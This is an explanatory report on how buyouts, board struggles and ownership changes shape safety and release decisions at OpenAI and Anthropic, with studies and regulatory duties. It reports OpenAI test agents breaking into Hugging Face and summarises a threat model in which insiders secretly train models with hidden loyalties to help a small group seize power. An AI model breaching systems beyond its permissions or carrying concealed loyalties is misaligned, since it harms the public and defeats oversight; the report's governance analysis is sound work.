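Some companies buy another company to end a project that competes with their own. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed the development of more than 16,000 drugs. Buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug when it overlapped with one of their own products. The study estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the purchases were meant to stop a future competitor, and that such purchases were especially common just below the deal size at which companies had to notify competition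 authorities.

An AI company could close a rival's project in the same way, and licence-and-hire deals also often avoid notification. But buyers of AI start-ups have usually wanted the staff to keep working, often on similar technology. Closing a competitor might improve safety by reducing the pressure to release models quickly, or harm it by eliminating a more careful developer.

Investors can change a company's research without buying the whole company. Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2014) studied hedge funds that bought stakes in companies and pressed for changes. The companies then innovated more efficiently because they moved assets to better uses. At an AI company, "better uses" would probably mean products with revenue, so a safety team could lose resources in a reorganisation that looked efficient by this measure.

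### Injuries after buyouts and under earnings pressure

Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, run them for a few years and then sell them. Many people expected these owners to cut corners on safety. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) tested this in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, using US government injury records. They studied 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industries.

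Before the buyouts, the acquired companies had roughly one injury a year for every 15 employees. The rate then fell by 11 to 15 percent relative to the comparison group, an improvement that appeared in the second year and was still present in the fourth. Surprise government inspections also found fewer violations, which suggests that the companies were not just reporting fewer injuries. Most of the job losses were at workplaces with low injury rates, so the new owners had not simply cut dangerous jobs.

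Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information, sometimes including safety data, and monitored it more closely. Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose investors traded their shares often. This fits the theory that the stock market had discouraged investments that pay off slowly, though Cohn and colleagues call that explanation speculative. Private equity firms may also have picked companies where improvements were easy to make.

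Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found more direct evidence of pressure from investors. Injury rates were higher at companies that exactly met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that narrowly succeeded also increased workers' workloads and cut discretionary spending. This can happen without a hostile bid. Anthropic is protected from such bids, but since its listing it has faced the same kind of quarterly expectations.

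Two other studies seem to conflict on whether shareholder scrutiny makes workplaces safer. *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety* reports that injuries and illnesses increased at companies that activist investors had targeted, particularly where the investors or the board were not politically liberal. Zhang (2025) found more injuries at companies whose shareholders were distracted, especially where governance was weak. Both could be true if attentive shareholders notice dangerous conditions and activists push for savings that create them. If so, the issues shareholders raise with managers may matter as much for safety as how much power shareholders have.

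These findings apply best to harms that cost an AI company money. Injuries keep employees off work and safety violations bring fines, so a private equity owner has a financial reason to prevent both. Cohn and colleagues found that companies where injuries fell more were more likely to go public later, which is usually the most profitable way for the owner to sell. An AI company's owner has a similar reason to fix faults that drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

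Customers can also benefit from a change of owner when they can see the results. Cohn and colleagues cite research by Bernstein and Sheen, who found that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity buyouts. A restaurant with a bad rating can lose business immediately. But most people a dangerous AI model might harm are not choosing whether to buy it, and few could judge its safety tests.

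Nobody can repeat Cohn's study for AI catastrophes, because there are too few companies and accidents. Suppose five companies each have a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance that none of them has one in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If worse governance doubled the yearly risk to 2 percent, that chance would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be poor evidence that governance had not raised the risk.

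Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as security breaches or models that ignored instructions, but these would be harder to verify than workplace injuries. US employers covered by the safety law must keep injury logs and show them to inspectors, who make about 100,000 visits a year. AI companies control most of the records of how their models behave in testing, so a new owner that reported fewer incidents might just be disclosing fewer of them.

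### Do companies owned by foundations behave differently?

Foundations control several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. As with OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, no bidder can buy control of these companies without the foundation's consent. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-controlled Danish companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

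This is the best available evidence that nonprofit control can last without ruining a business. It is weaker evidence that such control causes companies to survive longer, because founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already successful. Replacing managers less often is also a disadvantage when a manager is reckless. The study measured how long companies lasted but did not measure how many people they harmed.

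Low debt is probably where the comparison with OpenAI fails. A company that borrows little and pays for its plans out of profits can withstand a few years of disappointing its investors, but OpenAI still depends on investors' money to train its models.

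## How do changes of control affect safety decisions about AI models?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff assess new models and advise on their release, but the chief executive ordinarily has the final say, though at Anthropic one other employee must also agree. A new board could therefore change a release decision by replacing the chief executive, without rewriting many rules. It could not so easily remove the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the companies' legal duties. Past struggles for control are weak evidence of what a change of control would do, because both companies have also changed their safety rules while the same people were in charge.

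### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release and to some that only its own staff use. Employees first run automated tests of each model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing dangers significantly worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development.

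Staff then write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. After receiving its recommendation, the chief executive or his designate makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk. The framework also lets the chief executive decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot delay a release by withholding it. He or his designate appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

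The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can do this even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee has become more independent since OpenAI set it up in May 2024. Altman was a member at first, but he left that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. However, the framework gives the committee a right to review decisions but not a vote on each one, so a release goes ahead unless the committee learns of a problem and acts in time.

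OpenAI began changing its procedures after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused work on its coming model Astra and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Astra then became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

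Models must now pass a safety review before they move from isolated research computers to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the advisory group "may" review these judgements, with oversight by the Foundation's committee. This wording is looser than that of the 2025 framework, under which the group reviewed every covered release. OpenAI has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but describes this as the company's own decision, so the case does not show that the committee has used its power.

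### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, last revised in July 2026, relies on Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Company experts draft each report on the dangers of its public models and some internal ones, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to release or develop. They send their decision to the board and the Trust afterwards.

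Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Such an argument says that a dangerous model adds little to the total danger because competitors already offer something similar. The two executives could not act on it without the approval of the board and the Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as extra oversight for special cases, but such cases could become common if several companies build dangerous models at about the same time.

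The policy leaves room to avoid the vote. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether a marginal risk argument played a "major role". When Anthropic releases a model between Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not make clear whether the board and the Trust would have to approve this shorter analysis.

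Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days but does not have to delay a release while they work. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the Trust chose as directors.

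Kevin Frazier found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the board to decide on a dangerous release. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that the prospectus shows who can pause such a release, and that investors should test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Both can be right, because executives can have the authority to pause a release without any duty to ask the board first.

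### Could a new majority release a model that safety staff oppose?

A new majority of a company's directors might want to sell a model that safety staff oppose releasing because its safeguards are weak. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to appoint that majority. At Anthropic, the majority could form without any change of trustees if one of the four directors chosen by the Trust sided with the three elected by shareholders.

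| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | The board, at once | The board, at once |
| Release the model against staff advice | The chief executive, at once | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, at once |
| Replace the people who give or approve the advice | The chief executive appoints the advisory group | The policy gives the officer no fixed term |
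| Weaken the written policy | The chief executive, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Remove the main outside check | Only with the Foundation's agreement | Only with the Trust's agreement, or by the founders and employees overriding it |

OpenAI's new directors could tell the chief executive to release the model and replace him if he refused. His successor could accept the risk the same day. Halting the release would then be up to the Foundation's committee, which the company's directors could not overrule. If the new majority also controlled the Foundation's board, it could presumably put its own people on the committee. It would have to notify Delaware's attorney general of a significant change in governance, but this requirement does not include getting consent.

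The attorneys general could still object that the directors had put profit before safety. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI in 2025, and describes the most important as the rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. A court might need weeks to act, even in an urgent case.

Anthropic's trustees could respond more quickly to a new board majority, because they can replace the directors they chose once they have candidates ready. Until then, the board could amend the policy so that marginal risk arguments no longer needed the Trust's approval. The board would have to consult the trustees first but could ignore their answer. Anthropic must publish any new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders would at least know about the change.

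Safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can make it harder to release a model quietly, but they cannot veto a release. Anthropic must show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

### What followed past struggles?

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, six months after Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

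Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

The failed dismissal very probably contributed to Sutskever's departure, since he then had to work for the chief executive he had tried to remove. The link to Leike's departure is weaker. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and did not blame the change of directors. A research team can also fail to get scarce chips at a company with no boardroom dispute. The struggle may still have mattered, because it removed three directors who might have taken up his complaint.

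Two resignations in 2026 did not follow a struggle for control of a company. In one, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger was giving his own estimate, not Anthropic's response to Coxon.

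David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. By then, almost a year had passed since OpenAI's restructuring and less than three months since the Hugging Face break-in. The Financial Times had also reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

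Anthropic weakened a major safety promise without any change of control. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

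By contrast, OpenAI paused work on Astra that August. Altman and Brockman, who had both returned after the 2023 struggle, were in charge. The pause shows that leaders who survive a boardroom fight will sometimes accept a costly delay. But they acted after a serious and very public incident, so it is unclear how cautious they would have been without one.

A better test would compare how often safety staff and other staff left before and after a change of control, and make the same comparison at similar companies where control did not change. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the figures needed for this comparison.

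### Does secure control make a company more careful?

A struggle for control could make a company less careful even if the winner cares about safety. The winner has to reassure investors, as well as employees whose shares are worth more if the company grows quickly, and new products do this faster than safety research. Researchers who trusted the losing side also have a reason to leave. Each departure changes the advice the chief executive receives, because the people who stay are more likely to agree with him.

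Departures can have benefits elsewhere. Leike took his expertise from OpenAI to Anthropic, and outsiders can learn from public resignations about problems they could not otherwise see. But neither does much to make OpenAI's next release safer. A contest for control can also favour caution if the cautious side wins, as OpenAI's directors hoped when they dismissed Altman. The effect on safety depends on who wins and what they need from staff and investors afterwards.

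Secure control should help a company bear the sometimes substantial cost of safety, since nobody can use a bad quarter to replace its leaders. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its use of computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If a delayed model cost Anthropic a fifth of that, it would lose about $3.4 billion, or less than 3 percent of its cash and short-term investments.

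Anthropic could afford such a delay. Whether its founders would choose one is a different matter. The company's policy promises a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
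- Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then wait until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing if it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which may well be the most likely situation. thezvi also reads the prospectus as making automated AI research the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. So even founders whom no shareholder can remove may feel that they cannot delay.

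Some people argue that because the chief executive has the final say over releases, somebody should be able to replace a chief executive who accepts too much risk. But dismissal is a slow remedy for a bad release. Anthropic's directors ordinarily receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it, and by then the company may already have released the model. The threat of dismissal can influence the decision before release if the chief executive believes the directors would carry it out.

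A board that can remove a reckless chief executive can also remove a cautious one, for example if an impatient majority wants to release a dangerous model and the chief executive refuses. The power to remove leaders therefore protects the public only if the people who hold it care about safety and know enough to judge it. That is a good reason to give the power to people with no financial stake, such as Anthropic's trustees.

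### Could a few people use advanced AI to seize power?

Takeover defences against outsiders don't stop the people who already control an AI company from misusing that control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do these people's work, the plotters would need far fewer of them.

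"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly build AI systems that obey only him, for example to replace soldiers or officials. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to that person, and that loyalty could persist after the government or army began using them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and carry out cyberattacks better than anyone who might resist. Heads of state and generals could do some of this too, not only people in AI companies.

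This argument makes one founder's entrenched control look worse at an AI company than at an ordinary one. Employees can also check a company's leaders by threatening to resign. This worked at OpenAI in 2023, when employees were able to reverse a board decision because the company would have been worth little without them. If AI systems did most of the research, that threat would have much less force, and a chief executive could replace objectors with copies of a model.

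The argument depends on several uncertain steps. AI systems would have to become good enough to replace most of the people a coup needs, and armies would have to rely on them without detecting their hidden loyalties. Courts, rival companies and other countries might also resist. But a coup would be so harmful and hard to reverse that even a small chance of one justifies precautions, particularly those that are useful anyway, such as independent audits of what a model has been trained to do.

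Wider access would reduce one group's advantage but give more people the chance to misuse or steal a dangerous model. Davidson and colleagues favour a middle course in which several parties have access and can check one another. Moving control to the state would not solve the problem by itself, since a government could misuse the model too. The US government's attempt in 2026 to make Anthropic drop its limits on mass surveillance shows why a company's ability to refuse can matter.

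Anthropic's February 2026 policy includes recommendations for the industry that address part of this danger. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, it says, developers should stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on how people may use the models. Anthropic does not promise to meet that whole standard alone, but it plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. These records would hinder a secret plot, provided that someone the chief executive cannot dismiss also sees them.

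### Does OpenAI still promise to help a safer rival?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. The charter's example of when this might apply is that the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

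OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful developer that was close to AGI was meant to prevent a race in which nobody had time for safety work. The promise would be hard to apply. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and its leaders have an incentive to think their own project is safer. Two leading developers that agreed to stop competing might also break competition law. OpenAI's merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023 were the closest it has come to such an arrangement, but they ended within days.

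It is unclear whether the promise still stands, and it probably has little practical force. The charter is a public statement, so a competitor could not sue OpenAI to enforce it. The attorneys general's conditions protect OpenAI's mission, but they may not cover this particular way of pursuing it. A new board that wanted to keep competing could argue that no other project qualified, without withdrawing the promise.

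OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the opposite case, in which a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements if it announces the change, judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more careful than the competitor. The charter is less specific about helping a careful competitor, leaving the details to later agreements.

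### Which duties bind any owner?

A company normally keeps its legal duties when its shareholders or directors change. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

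A new owner of OpenAI would have to follow the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* but could also rewrite it. The framework, written to comply with the act, commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed what OpenAI itself judges acceptable. OpenAI must show important changes to the Foundation's committee and publish them with reasons within 30 days, so it could release a model under weaker rules before the public learned of them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

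Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying, and the subsidiary's board oversees these risks. A new controller of the parent company could presumably replace the subsidiary's directors, but the subsidiary would still have the same duties.

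| Source of the duty | Who must comply | Can anyone use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of very large models, with more duties for those that have high revenue | No one has to approve a release, but the attorney general can seek fines afterwards |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU |
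| Attorneys general's conditions | OpenAI and its Foundation | The Foundation's safety committee can |
| White House commitments | Six companies that agreed to them | No, because they are voluntary |

The conditions set by the attorneys general come closest to a veto that a new board of the commercial company could not remove, but they apply only to OpenAI and depend on the committee's willingness to act. California's law and the EU AI Act cover more developers, but neither requires a company to get government permission before releasing a model.

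Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to White House commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A new board could withdraw from the agreement without breaking the law, though it would have to explain its withdrawal to the government and the public. Auditors also need to report to somebody who can act on their warnings. SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk if he ignored a warning.
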